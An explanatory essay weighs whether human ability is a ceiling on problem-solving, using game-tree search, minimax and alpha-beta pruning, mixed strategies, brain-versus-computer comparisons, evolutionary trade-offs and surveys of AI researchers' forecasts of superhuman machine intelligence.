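# Is the human brain a ceiling on problem-solving ability? What machine search and optimisation show

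## The question, the argument and the basic ideas of search

Problem-solving means finding an action, a plan or an answer that meets some goal. For most of history, the human brain was the best problem-solver anyone knew of. Computers have since overtaken people at arithmetic, at chess and Go, and at many kinds of planning and scheduling. Much of that success comes from *search*, which means finding a good answer by generating and comparing many candidates. Some philosophers and forecasters conclude from these cases that human ability is not a natural upper bound on problem-solving, and that machines could in time become better than the best people at nearly everything people do with their minds. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) is the best-known statement of that view.

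A *ceiling* is a level of problem-solving ability that no system can exceed. If the human brain is at the ceiling, the best human performance is the best possible. Three questions are easily confused here: whether machines can exceed people at some tasks, whether they can do so at all tasks, and how much better than people any system can be. Someone can answer yes to the first, be unsure about the second, and suspect that the possible improvement is often small.

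### The argument in steps

AI Impacts (2022), a research group in Berkeley, California, set out the case as a chain of ten short claims. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gives a briefer version and takes from Bostrom its comparison of brains with computers. The part that concerns ability runs like this:

1. Machines already match or exceed people at some tasks, among them calculation, game-playing and image recognition.
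2. Human brains exist, so human-level intelligence is physically possible.
3. Brains evolved under constraints that machines escape. A brain has to fit inside a skull and run on little energy, whereas a computer can fill a warehouse and its parts can signal far faster than neurons.
4. Nothing known places human brains near the limit of possible intelligence.
5. So systems substantially better than people are very probably possible, and human ability is not a ceiling.

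AI Impacts points out a problem with the claim that brains prove human-level intelligence is possible, which is that no single brain performs every task as well as the best person at that task. Each brain might have room for the knowledge of only one career, and a machine able to do any career might then cost far more than a brain. AI Impacts therefore takes the whole human population as the proof, and counts only the labour of the one person who does a task as the cost of that task. "Human level" in this debate therefore means a standard that no individual meets, only humanity as a whole.

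Carlsmith's list of the brain's constraints covers cell count, energy, communication speed, signalling frequency, memory, component reliability and the rate of input and output. *Plenty of Room Above Us*, a short popular statement of the same view, adds two more. The brain cannot quickly do a computation that needs more than about a hundred sequential steps, and people can barely inspect their own mental procedures, let alone edit them. These differences are real, but escaping a constraint helps only where that constraint was limiting performance. For example, a doctor who lacks a test result will not diagnose better by thinking a thousand times faster.

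The argument depends mostly on the claim that nothing known places brains near the limit, which is an argument from absence of evidence. Carlsmith is confident that human abilities are "nowhere near any sort of hard limit", partly because cognitive ability varies among people and between species. This variation shows that ability comes in degrees and that most people fall short of what a human brain can do, but it does not show how far the best human brains fall short of what any system could do. The top of the observed range may be a limit, or it may just be the point evolution had reached. *Plenty of Room Above Us* takes the second view and calls the human level an accidental marker, set by such things as the slow firing of neurons and the width of the birth canal. AI Impacts is more guarded and concedes that it has seen no careful accounting of how much room there is above human performance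 across tasks.

After arguing that superhuman systems are possible, AI Impacts argues that people could build them, and probably will. Something can be physically possible even if nobody can build it. A waterfall that exactly repeats what Niagara Falls did over the last ten minutes is possible, because Niagara did it, but nobody could make it happen again. AI Impacts thinks minds are different, because existing programs already do many human-like tasks at some level, and it would be surprising if doing them better took utterly different methods. It also argues that the economic value of superhuman systems gives people a motive to build them, though it considers this step relatively uncertain. Whether anyone builds a better problem-solver doesn't affect whether one could exist.

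The word "superhuman" can also mean different things. AI Impacts calls a set of AI systems superhuman if together they reach human level at virtually all tasks and substantially surpass it at some. This is a stronger condition than being *narrowly superhuman*, which means better than the best people at one kind of task, as a chess program is. A system is *generally superhuman* if it is better than the best people at virtually all cognitive tasks, which is a much stronger condition than either. A reader could accept every step of the argument and still doubt that anything will ever be generally superhuman.

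### Three readings of "ceiling"

The claim that human ability is a ceiling is false for individual tasks such as arithmetic. Few people can multiply two ten-digit numbers in their heads, and none can do it as fast as a calculator. *Human ≠ AGI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) lists narrow programs that do things no unaided person can, such as telling someone's sex, age and smoking status from a photograph of the retina, or recovering a password from the sound of typing. Neither side of the argument disputes such examples.

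The claim is disputed when it is applied to ability across all tasks. Yampolskiy argues against it by denying that human intelligence is general. He says people seem general to themselves because they notice only the tasks they can do. He borrows a thought experiment from the AI researcher Yann LeCun. About a million nerve fibres leave each eye. Suppose a surgeon cuts them in infancy and inserts a device that reconnects them in a fixed but random order. All the information still arrives, but LeCun is sure that the child would never learn to see as well as other people, because the wiring of the visual cortex is largely local and relies on neighbouring fibres carrying neighbouring parts of the image.

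If LeCun is right that the brain is a specialised organ, much better performance should be possible on tasks far from its speciality. It does not follow that a machine can beat the brain at the tasks it is specialised for. Yampolskiy's definition of a true artificial general intelligence (AGI) includes those tasks, because it requires a system to be able to learn anything that any other agent can learn. Such a system would surpass people, but the definition gives no reason to think that anyone can build one. Yampolskiy comes closer to evidence when he imagines all the narrow programs of 2020 joined into a single agent. He thinks this agent would outperform any individual person on average over all possible problems, though perhaps not humanity as a whole. That conclusion depends heavily on including all possible problems in the average, since most of them are problems that nobody has.

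Two minds may be impossible to rank if each is good at different things. Carlsmith accepts that intelligence has many dimensions but doesn't think this rules out comparison, since houses also differ in many ways and a mansion can still be better to live in than a shack. This reply is fair when one mind is ahead on nearly every dimension, but it helps very little in ranking a system that beats every mathematician and handles errands badly.

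The philosopher David Thorstad raises a different doubt in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022). He grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but denies that self-improving machines would then quickly become at least as far above the cleverest person as that person is above a mouse, in David Chalmers's comparison. One of his reasons is that good ideas become harder to find once the easy ones have been found. Another is that a process runs no faster than its slowest part allows. If engineers can shrink nine-tenths of a program's running time to nothing but can't shorten the last tenth, the program becomes ten times faster and then stops improving. Thorstad adds that mathematicians and computer scientists have worked on search algorithms for a very long time, and if the best of these are already close to the best achievable, further effort will bring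 little extra speed.

These are serious objections to an explosive rise in machine ability, but they give weaker support to the idea of a human ceiling. Neither the fishing-pond argument nor the slowest-component argument gives a reason to expect progress to stop at the level of the human brain in particular. Thorstad also concedes that falling research productivity may not severely hinder work that goes only slightly beyond current knowledge. A limit on search algorithms would also apply to every solver that uses them, including people.

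The remaining reading concerns useful advantage, which depends on *headroom*, the gap between the best human performance on a task and the best performance possible. Where headroom is small, a vastly better mind gains almost nothing. AI Impacts gives everyday examples, such as choosing lunch from a menu, making a booking or writing down a phone number, where people already get most of the available value.

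Noughts and crosses is the extreme case. The board has nine squares, so the players can fill it in at most 9 × 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 362,880 orders, and a patient child can learn to play perfectly. Two perfect players always draw, so there is no headroom for even the most powerful computer imaginable to do better than a person who has learnt the game.

A Go board has 361 points, each of which can be empty, black or white. That gives 3 to the power 361 arrangements, or roughly 1 followed by 172 zeros, including those the rules forbid. No person or machine can work through them all, so nobody knows what perfect play looks like or can tell from the rules how far the best human play falls short of it. We can see that there is room for improvement only when something plays better than the best people do.

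AI Impacts adds that, even for tasks involving bookings or phone numbers, a machine may do no better than a person but still work far faster or more cheaply. That advantage may be the one that matters to an employer, but it is different from solving the problem better. Critics who hold that most tasks are unlike chess are claiming that those tasks leave little room to improve on human performance. One can accept that claim without believing there is any ceiling on intelligence.

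### Tree search and minimax

The simplest way for a machine to find a good move in a game is to look ahead. The possible moves form a tree. Each move the player can make is a branch from the starting position, each reply is a further branch from the end of that one, and so on until the game ends or the machine stops searching. *Tree search* is search through these branching sequences. It also works for puzzles and plans, with actions in place of moves.

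Games are difficult to search because an opponent makes half the choices. *Minimax* deals with this by assuming the opponent will make the best replies and choosing the move with the best worst-case outcome. In this example, a player must choose between moves A and B, and the opponent then has two possible replies to each. The numbers give the value of each resulting position to the player.

| Player's move | Worth of the position after each reply | Worst case |
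|---|---|---|
| A | 3 or 12 | 3 |
| B | 2 or 8 | 2 |

The opponent wants the number low, so they will pick the reply that leaves 3 after A and the one that leaves 2 after B. The player compares 3 with 2 and chooses A. The 12 doesn't affect the choice, because a competent opponent will never allow it. If the 8 were a 20, B would have the highest possible outcome and the higher average, 11 against 7.5, but minimax would still pick A, because B would still be worth only 2 against good play.

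The same method works for a deeper tree. The program scores the positions at the tips and works back towards the root, taking the lowest value where the opponent is to move and the highest where the player is. In noughts and crosses it can do this for the entire game, and so play perfectly.

The number of tips grows quickly. If every position offers 30 moves, looking four moves ahead means 30 × 30 × 30 × 30 = 810,000 positions to score, and each further move multiplies the number by 30. *Alpha-beta pruning* reduces the work without changing the answer. In the small tree above, a program working from left to right scores the replies to A as 3 and 12, so A is worth 3. It then finds that the first reply to B is worth 2. B is therefore worth at most 2, because the opponent can choose that reply, and the player can already get 3 by choosing A. The program skips the other reply to B, since no value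 there could make B better than A.

Alpha-beta pruning is named after two values that the program updates as it searches. Alpha is the best result the player can already secure, and beta is the best result the opponent can already secure. When a branch's result can no longer fall between them, the program abandons that branch.

Skipping one position out of four makes little difference, but the reductions compound in a large tree if the program looks at good moves early. If it had examined B first, it would have had to score all four positions. A tree with *b* moves at each position and an even depth of *d* moves has *b* to the power *d* tips. With the best possible ordering, the program has to score only about twice *b* to the power *d*/2 of them. For 30 moves and a depth of four, the exact count is 1,799 instead of 810,000, so the change of method reduces the count 450-fold on the same hardware.

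Pruning alone does not let a program search to the end of a game of Go or chess, so a practical program stops at some depth and estimates the value of the positions there. It does this with a *scoring function*, a rule that rates how good a candidate is. In chess, a crude one might add up the value of the pieces on each side. The program can go wrong by not looking far enough ahead or by misjudging the positions it reaches. A better scoring function can make up for a shallower search, just as better judgement can for a human player.

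### Equilibrium strategies

Minimax in this form suits games where players take turns and can see everything. In many conflicts, the two sides choose at the same time or hide information from each other, so an opponent can learn and exploit any fixed choice.

In a game with two coins, the row player and the column player each show heads or tails at the same time, and the column player pays the row player the amount in the table. The game is *zero-sum*, meaning that whatever one player wins, the other loses.

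| | Column shows heads | Column shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| Row shows heads | 2 | 0 |
| Row shows tails | 0 | 1 |

If the row player always shows heads, hoping to win 2, the column player will soon respond by always showing tails, and the row player will win nothing. Always showing tails fails in the same way. The row player should instead choose at random, with the right odds. Suppose the row player shows heads with probability *p*. The row player then wins 2*p* on average if the column player shows heads, and 1 − *p* if the column player shows tails. The row player wants the lower of these two averages to be as high as possible. Raising *p* increases the first and decreases the second, so the best choice makes them equal. Setting 2*p* = 1 − *p* gives *p* = 1/3. Showing heads one time in three guarantees an average of 2/3 per round whatever the column player does, whereas tossing a fair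 coin would guarantee only 1/2.

By also showing heads one time in three, the column player can hold the row player to an average of 2/3, whatever the row player does. Since the row player can guarantee that same average, 2/3 is the *value* of the game. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many choices has such a value. An *equilibrium strategy* in such a game is a strategy, often randomised, that guarantees the game's value whatever the opponent does.

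The coin game has a true ceiling, because no row player, human or machine, can average more than 2/3 against a column player who mixes correctly. A person can reach that figure by rolling a die and showing heads only on a one or a two, so a machine can do no better against a good opponent, much as in noughts and crosses. Poker has the same structure as the coin game, but it is so large that finding the right odds takes a great deal of computation, and a fast machine can have an advantage there.

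An equilibrium strategy is safe, but it does not always win the most against a weak opponent. If the column player shows heads every time, a row player who sticks to one in three still averages 2/3, while a row player who notices and switches to heads wins 2 every round.

### Optimisation, and speed against quality

*Optimisation* is search without an opponent. It means finding the option that scores highest on a stated measure, within stated constraints. Suppose a delivery van must leave a depot, visit ten addresses and return. Shorter trips score higher, and the constraints might be the size of the van and the hours at which shops accept deliveries. There are 1,814,400 possible round trips, counting a route and its reverse as one. A computer can check them all, but fifty stops create too many routes to check, so programs need cleverer ways to discard bad routes without examining each one.

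People are fairly good at finding short routes by eye. But the AI researcher François Chollet, in a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, points out that they do so much worse when asked to find the longest route that a very simple mechanical rule beats them. The stops and possible routes are the same in both tasks, and only the scoring function differs. The human skill therefore seems specific to a particular kind of goal rather than a general ability to search.

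The dependence on a scoring function limits machines as well. A search program can only find what its scoring function rewards. The right function is easy to write down for a van route, but nobody can write one for a good marriage or a wise foreign policy. Success in games and optimisation is direct evidence about problems with a reliable score. Anyone who extends the general argument to problems without one needs a further reason to think that machines can learn to judge such things well. Much of the disagreement about whether machines can exceed people at *all* tasks is about this point.

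Bostrom distinguishes several ways a mind might surpass the human one. In Yampolskiy's summary, a speed superintelligence resembles a faster human, a collective superintelligence resembles a group of humans, and a quality superintelligence does what humans cannot do. Tree search shows why the difference between speed and quality matters. Suppose a program looks ahead without pruning in a game with 30 moves at each position, and someone gives it a computer a thousand times faster. Since 30 × 30 is 900, the program can now search about two moves further. With perfect pruning, the same speed-up would add about four moves. Very large gains in speed can therefore produce small gains in depth, and how much the extra depth improves play depends on the game. A better method, or better judgement of positions, may help more.

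The line between the two is not sharp. With enough paper, a person could carry out alpha-beta pruning by hand and reach the same move as the program, so the program's advantage there is purely speed. But human lifetimes are limited, so Yampolskiy suggests testing whether a task is beyond human learning by estimating how fast a person could take in what it requires and checking whether 120 years would be enough. If not, the task is out of human reach, though a machine may finish it in seconds.

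Groups extend the range of human problem-solving in another way, because a thousand people can examine a thousand candidate solutions at once. Carlsmith accepts that organisations outperform individuals on work that divides up well, but replies that human abilities still limit them. His reply is most convincing where each step depends on the one before, as in a calculation where extra staff cannot start the fortieth step until someone has finished the thirty-ninth.

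### How widely researchers hold the view

AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences and journals four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The central question is about *high-level machine intelligence*. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the report on the first round, with 352 respondents, defines this as the point at which unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A respondent who gives any date for it denies that human workers set a ceiling, at least on the ordinary reading of "every task". AI Impacts asked separately how far above human workers machines could go.

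That question is how likely it is that, within a given time after high-level machine intelligence, machines will be "vastly better than humans at all professions". In AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, which had 738 respondents, the median answer for thirty years was 60%. The median for two years was 10% in the 2016 round, according to Thorstad. On these figures, the typical respondent thought a large margin over people was more likely than not, but a sudden one was unlikely. The median 2022 response to the claim that machine intelligence would set off an explosion of further improvement was "about even chance".

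Expected dates have moved closer since then. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023, and the combined forecast gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving by 2047. AI Impacts collected answers for the latest round, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. The Hungarian business site Portfolio reports in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) that the group sent invitations to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 replies (about 10%), and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. It reports that the 50% date was now 2042.

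The same respondents' answers about jobs are hard to reconcile with that date. In 2024 they predicted that machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people by 2098, 56 years later. Yet occupations are made of tasks, so machines that can do every task better should also be able to do every occupation. Portfolio reports that the surveyors do not know why the gap is so large. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) puts the gap in the 2023 round at more than 69 years and treats it as a framing effect, in which the wording of a question shifts the answer, so these opinions are not firm.

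Forecasts of superintelligence also depend on who is asked. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, posted in 2025) reports a poll from 2012 and 2013 in which experts expected superintelligence less than thirty years after human-level AI. But the largest group of respondents came from a conference on artificial general intelligence, as *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) points out, and people who attend such a conference probably lean towards early dates. The same paper describes a poll by the computer scientist Oren Etzioni, who wrote to 193 Fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a more senior and more mixed group. None of those who replied expected superintelligence within ten years, 7.5% expected it in ten to twenty-five years, and 67.5% thought it would take longer than that. The other 25%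 chose "never", which could mean either that such a machine is impossible or that nobody will manage to build it.

Both polls are old, and the field has changed a lot since. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from universities and leading AI companies in August and September 2025. The interviewees agreed that AI systems might come to improve themselves repeatedly, but disagreed about how soon. The academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the company researchers.

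## What biology and engineering say about the brain's limits

The human brain has about 100 billion neurons, connected by 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion synapses, and runs on about 20 watts. Carlsmith gives these figures and, following Bostrom, compares the brain with a computer on each of the constraints he lists. The figures for working memory, the small amount of information a person can hold in mind while thinking, come from Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016), which reviews research on human expertise and discusses its implications for machines.

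### Brain and computer, item by item

| | Brain | Computer | Arithmetic | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firing rate against clock rate | A few hundred times a second at most | About 2 billion ticks a second (2 GHz) | 2,000,000,000 ÷ 200 = 10 million times faster | Carlsmith |
| Signal speed | A few hundred metres a second at most | 300 million metres a second, with optical links | 300,000,000 ÷ 300 = 1 million times faster | Carlsmith |
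| Size | Has to fit inside a skull | Can fill a warehouse | No fixed ratio | Carlsmith |
| Energy | About 20 watts | Whatever its owner can supply | 20 watts × 24 hours = 0.48 kilowatt-hours a day for the brain | Carlsmith |
| Working memory | About three causes and six steps in one mental simulation | Thousands of variables or more in one simulation | 1,000 ÷ 3 = over 300 times as many | Sotala |
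| Fatigue | Tires after hours, degrades after decades | Need not do either | No fixed ratio | Carlsmith |
| Copying and editing | Extremely hard | Routine | No fixed ratio | Carlsmith |

The ratio of processor clock speed to neuron firing rate compares unlike things. A neuron has 1,000 to 10,000 synapses on average and combines many signals before it fires, whereas one tick of a processor's clock completes only a small step of arithmetic. Published ratios also vary widely. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) gives microprocessors a speed advantage of a million to a billion times.

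Signal speed affects how big a thinking system can usefully be. At 300 metres a second, a signal crosses a 15-centimetre brain in half a thousandth of a second. It would take a third of a second to cross a brain 100 metres long, so distant regions would be idle most of the time while signals travelled between them. Light covers 150 kilometres in half a thousandth of a second, so signals can cross a warehouse-sized computer in less time than they take to cross a brain.

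The brain's energy limit comes from food. Half a kilowatt-hour a day is very little for a data centre, but it was a lot for an animal that had to find its own meals. The brain does a great deal with that energy, but machines can get past the limit by using more power, without using it more efficiently than the brain does.

Working memory is harder to compare. Sotala points out that a programmer cannot enlarge a simulated brain's working memory by adding memory chips, because differences between people may come from how well they separate relevant from irrelevant information. If so, a machine needs better organisation as well as more storage. Copying is easier to compare, since training a second surgeon as good as the first takes decades, while a company can put a trained program on every computer it owns. Copying increases the amount of work the program can do but doesn't make it more skilled.

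### Serial speed and total computing power

Clock rate mainly indicates *serial speed*, the number of steps a system can do per second when each step depends on the one before. At 200 firings a second, the brain is limited to about a hundred sequential steps in half a second. People can recognise a face in less time than that because the brain works in parallel, with enormous numbers of neurons active together.

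Carlsmith's figures give a rough upper bound on that parallel work. If each of 100 trillion synapses passed on 100 signals a second, the brain would handle 10¹⁶ signals a second. With 1,000 trillion synapses and 300 signals each, the total would be 3 × 10¹⁷. The real number must be much lower, since neurons usually fire well below their maximum rate. But a single processor core that does one operation per tick does only 2 × 10⁹ a second, so the brain can still do far more in total, even though its neurons are slower.

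In his 2020 report *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith estimated the computation in the brain's signalling at 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations a second. He thought 10¹⁵ would more likely than not be enough to do what a brain does, given the right software, and put the chance of needing more than 10²¹ at under 10%.

Nvidia's H100, a 2022 AI chip that newer models have since overtaken, does about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the low-precision arithmetic that AI programs use. By Carlsmith's middle estimate, one H100 matches a brain but draws up to 700 watts, 35 times as much power. If matching a brain takes 10¹⁷ operations a second, it would need a hundred chips, and at 10²¹ it would need a million. These totals assume that the chips can fetch data and exchange results fast enough to run at full speed, which is often difficult. Matching a brain also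 depends on software that Carlsmith thought might be very hard to write. Hardware does not look like a barrier to reaching the human level, but the uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude.

More computing power does not guarantee better thinking. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, Walsh (2016) adapts an idea from the writer Vernor Vinge to argue that a dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess. Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, replies that nobody has given a dog thousands of years to learn. He adds that an old Intel 286 processor is too slow to transcribe live speech but could do so if it ran faster.

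The comparison with the processor works only if the speech program already exists. Extra speed makes a slow method faster, but the dog may not have a method to speed up. Yampolskiy also cites reports of people who lack most of their brain tissue yet think almost normally. He takes these as a sign that brain structures are more general than they seem, but the reports also suggest that neuron count is a poor guide to ability.

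### What evolution was selecting for

Natural selection favours whatever helps an animal leave descendants, and for most of human history proving theorems did not help. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that people can do science only by repurposing a general reasoning ability that evolved for survival. It quotes Bostrom's remark that humans are probably "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization".

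The reasoning behind this remark is that culture changes much faster than genes. People went from the first farms to computers in roughly ten thousand years, which left evolution little time to improve their brains. The first species able to build a civilisation should therefore be only slightly above the minimum intelligence needed to do it.

"Stupidest possible" is a stronger claim than that reasoning supports. Competition between human groups, for example, could have pushed intelligence well past the minimum needed for civilisation before farming began. The argument does explain why we shouldn't expect the first civilised species to have the best possible brain, but it doesn't show how much better a brain could be.

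Sotala lists two more constraints on the brain, besides the narrow birth canal, slow signalling and high energy use, that are unrelated to how useful extra intelligence would be. Wiring takes up a growing share of the brain's volume as it gains neurons, and ion channels, the tiny gates that produce a neuron's signals, are unreliable.

He expects the benefits of extra intelligence to shrink sharply at some point, but sees no obvious reason why that point should fall exactly where human biology stops. He also allows that the benefits may have been shrinking all along while remaining large enough for natural selection to keep favouring more intelligence.

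Comparison with chimpanzees suggests that modest changes to a brain can have large effects. The human brain is only about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, and Sotala cites Yudkowsky's argument that size alone cannot explain the difference in ability. Brain size responds quickly to selection, so if size were enough, humans would probably have evolved from apes much faster. Better organisation must have mattered too. This is encouraging for anyone trying to design a better mind, but the evidence only covers improvements up to the human level.

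### Do gains in one ability cost another?

A good objection to all this is that if a better memory or longer attention were purely an advantage, some of our ancestors would have had it and left more descendants. Small genetic changes can improve memory in laboratory animals, so people presumably lack such improvements because they have drawbacks.

Some of the downside of persistence comes from the task itself. Suppose a forager picks 10 berries from a bush in the first minute, 6 in the second, 3 in the third and 1 in the fourth, and the next bush is two minutes' walk away. Leaving each bush after one minute yields 10 berries every three minutes, or 3.3 a minute. Staying for two minutes raises the rate to 4 a minute, but staying for three lowers it to 3.8, and staying for four lowers it to 3.3. More persistence therefore helps a forager who leaves too early but harms one who already leaves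 at the right time. Stimulants that lengthen attention seem to have a similar effect, since they tend to help people who do badly without them and do little for people who do well.

Improving one ability can also weaken another, because they share a limited brain. If a brain had 10 units of tissue to divide between remembering details and spotting patterns, and performance at each were the square root of its share, an equal split would give 2.24 for both. Moving three units to memory would raise memory by 0.59, to 2.83, but lower pattern-spotting by 0.82, to 1.41.

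Solomon Shereshevsky, a Russian journalist whom the psychologist Alexander Luria studied for decades, may be a real case of this. Luria could find no limit to his memory, but Shereshevsky complained that he had trouble remembering faces, because their expressions kept changing.

This objection explains well why people are not already cleverer, and it gives a reason to doubt that a pill will make them so. It is much weaker against machines. If the imaginary brain had 1,000 units instead of 10, it would still face the trade-off, but an equal split would give 22.4 for each ability, ten times better at both.

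Sotala does not address this objection directly, but his list of constraints provides an answer, since a machine is not limited by the size of a birth canal or the food it can gather. *Humans shouldn't make themselves smarter*, a satirical post on the forum LessWrong, makes the same point by imagining Precambrian researchers who announce that walking on land is probably impossible because gills don't work in air.

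Some trade-offs limit machines too. A robot that picks and walks at the forager's speed can't average more than 4 berries a minute either. It could calculate exactly when to leave each bush, but a forager who already leaves after two minutes can't gain from better timing. When a trade-off is part of the task itself, a better mind can only find the best compromise, and experienced people may already be close to it.

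### What the limits gave us

Human limitations also explain some of the things people are good at. In *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, Griffiths (2020) starts from people's limited time, computation and communication, and derives familiar features of human thinking from each.

Human lives are short, so people have to learn from few examples. Anyone who needed thousands of encounters with tigers to learn to recognise one would have died before learning. Even a long life lasts less than a million hours (about 114 years). GPT-3, a language model from 2020, trained on over 400 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Griffiths calculates that a person speaking 150 words a minute without stopping would need more than 5,000 years to say that much.

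People can learn from much less data than machines because they have useful *inductive biases*, meaning anything other than the data that influences what a learner concludes. Griffiths suggests that evolution supplied some of these biases, much as earlier training prepares a machine. Comparing one lifetime with one training run therefore makes people look somewhat more efficient than they are, because a newborn already has some of these biases.

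Limited computation leads people to divide a problem into smaller goals. For example, mathematicians know that any position of a Rubik's cube can be solved in at most 20 moves, but the methods that the fastest human solvers use take around 50. People solve one side first, then work through further stages with sequences they have memorised, and the whole method fits in a short booklet. The shortest solutions have no such structure and come from a gigantic table. People therefore use about 30 extra moves so that they can follow a method a brain can store.

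People have to teach, write and specialise because nobody can copy the contents of one brain into another. These habits let each generation build on the last. A machine that can send its data directly to another machine may not need them.

Griffiths concludes that machines free of these limits may have a different kind of intelligence. A machine with vast computing power has no automatic advantage where data are scarce, as in cosmology or particle physics, though Griffiths does not claim that people learn from small amounts of data as well as is possible. Sotala thinks it at least plausible that machines could learn from fewer examples than people need, if their designers improved on human working memory and attention. That is a reasonable guess, but he has no example of a machine that does so across all kinds of task.

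### How wide is the human range?

Some people use the differences in intelligence among humans to judge how far intelligence could exceed ours. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, argues that the gap between a "village idiot" and Einstein is tiny. In Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, the blogger Scott Alexander explains the reasoning. By measures such as number of neurons or the amount of evolution required, mice and chimpanzees are very far apart, while all human brains are nearly alike. A steadily improving machine might therefore pass from ordinary to brilliant very quickly.

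*The range of human intelligence*, by AI Impacts, gives evidence that the range is wide. A beginner at chess has an Elo rating of about 800 and a world champion about 2800, and the difference between two players' ratings predicts their expected score. Chess programs took roughly forty years to improve from 1300 to 2800. Go programs took about 25 years to cover most of the human range. A draughts program could challenge a respectable amateur in 1952, but no program beat the second-highest-rated player ever until 1994. Outside games, a 1957 study of scientists found that the most productive researchers in a laboratory often produced at least ten times as much as the least productive.

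Most of the evidence on machines comes from board games, and AI Impacts is unsure how much of the human variation comes from training or from abilities other than general intelligence. Still, the evidence shows that brains of nearly the same design can perform very differently. AI Impacts suggests harmful mutations as one explanation. Breaking a random part can make a machine much worse, but that doesn't mean the machine was easy to design or that adding a random part will improve it.

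Alexander suggests another explanation on Slate Star Codex. He compares the brain to a child's powerful computer that her parents have locked so that it runs only the building game Minecraft. If she needs a calculator, she has to build one out of Minecraft blocks, and it runs extremely slowly despite the powerful hardware. People may likewise play chess indirectly, with a brain that evolved for other things, and some may be better than others at using its full power. This fits LeCun's picture of a specialised brain, which would leave more room to improve on human performance in chess than in seeing or walking. Alexander thinks driving is a problem for this explanation, because it relies on abilities the brain does seem built for, and yet by 2017 self-driving cars had stalled for some time between the level of the worst human drivers and that of the best.

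Yudkowsky is measuring how similar brains are and AI Impacts how widely results vary, so both could be right. Like the variation that Carlsmith cites, neither measure extends past the best human. The range of human chess ratings ended at 2800 because the world champion played at that level, and its width could not show whether programs would stop at 2850 or keep improving. The width does matter for how long machines will take to cross the range.

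Even among the most able people, those with higher ability tend to achieve more. Sotala cites the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which has followed more than 5,000 exceptionally talented Americans for decades. In a group drawn from the most able 1% of the population, 32% of the top quarter earned doctorates and 7.5% earned patents, compared with 20% and 3.8% of the bottom quarter. Among people with one-in-10,000 ability, 19% earned patents.

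Benefits were evidently still growing at the top of the human range. However, doctorates and patents also depend on schooling, ambition and opportunity, and the upward trend gives little evidence of what would happen beyond the highest level measured.

### Limits that may lie above us

Walsh accepts that human intelligence is nothing special, and in 2016 he expected superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years. But he doubts that there is necessarily much room beyond human intelligence. Nothing can travel faster than light, and nobody can predict exactly when an atom will decay, so any thinking machine will have physical limits, even if they are looser than a brain's.

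Complex systems can also have limits that nobody would predict from their parts. Walsh's example is Dunbar's number, the limit of 100 to 250 stable relationships per person suggested by the link between brain size and group size in primates. Intelligence may have a similar limit. Walsh sees no reason to think that people are close to it, or that it must be far above them.

A system could keep improving forever and still never pass a fixed limit. Walsh imagines one in which each improvement is half the size of the one before. If the first adds half of the system's original ability, the next a quarter and the next an eighth, it will never become twice as able as it was at the start.

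Yampolskiy answers that shrinking gains can also add up without limit, as in the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + .... He is right about the mathematics, but that sum grows so slowly that it takes 12,367 terms to pass 10. Nobody knows whether improvements in intelligence follow either pattern.

Yampolskiy agrees that limits exist in general but thinks they may be too far away for any machine to reach in practice. This is possible, but neither he nor Walsh estimates how far away they are.

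The case against a ceiling exactly at the human level is stronger. Food supplies and the width of the pelvis helped to set the size of the human brain, while a limit on every possible mind would come from physics or the nature of complex problems. There is no known reason for these two limits to coincide. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) adds that a limit at the human level becomes harder to defend each time machines pass people in another field, and that an upper bound on intelligence would not necessarily stop a system at Einstein's level from improving further.

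None of this shows whether the next limit is just above the best human thinkers or far beyond them. The limit is known exactly for a few tasks, such as noughts and crosses and draughts, which researchers solved in 2007. Nobody has a solution of that kind for medicine or engineering, so we don't know how far beyond the best humans it is possible to go in those fields.

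## What mathematics says about limits on every solver

Some limits are part of the problem itself, so they apply to brains and computers alike. The most common comes from exponential growth, in which each small increase in the size of a problem multiplies the work of solving it.

### How much further a faster machine can see

A chess player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position, so looking four moves ahead (two by each side) means examining about 1.5 million positions.

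Suppose, generously, that the gap between clock rate and firing rate lets a machine examine positions 10 million times as fast as a human rival who uses the same method. Looking four moves further than the rival multiplies the work by 1.5 million, and looking five further multiplies it by 52.5 million. In the same time, the machine can therefore look about 4.5 moves further than the rival, or just over two by each side.

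With ideal alpha-beta pruning, each further move multiplies the work by only about 5.9, the square root of 35. The same speed advantage then lets a program search about nine more moves ahead. Even an advantage this large adds little depth, so a strong program also needs good pruning and judgement.

In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, Claude Shannon (1950) estimated that a 40-move chess game could go in about 10¹²⁰ ways. A machine that checked one game every microsecond would need about 10¹⁰⁶ years to choose its first move, far more than the "over 10⁹⁰ years" Shannon gave. Many sequences of moves lead to the same position, so there are only about 10⁴³ possible positions, but a table of them would still be too large to store.

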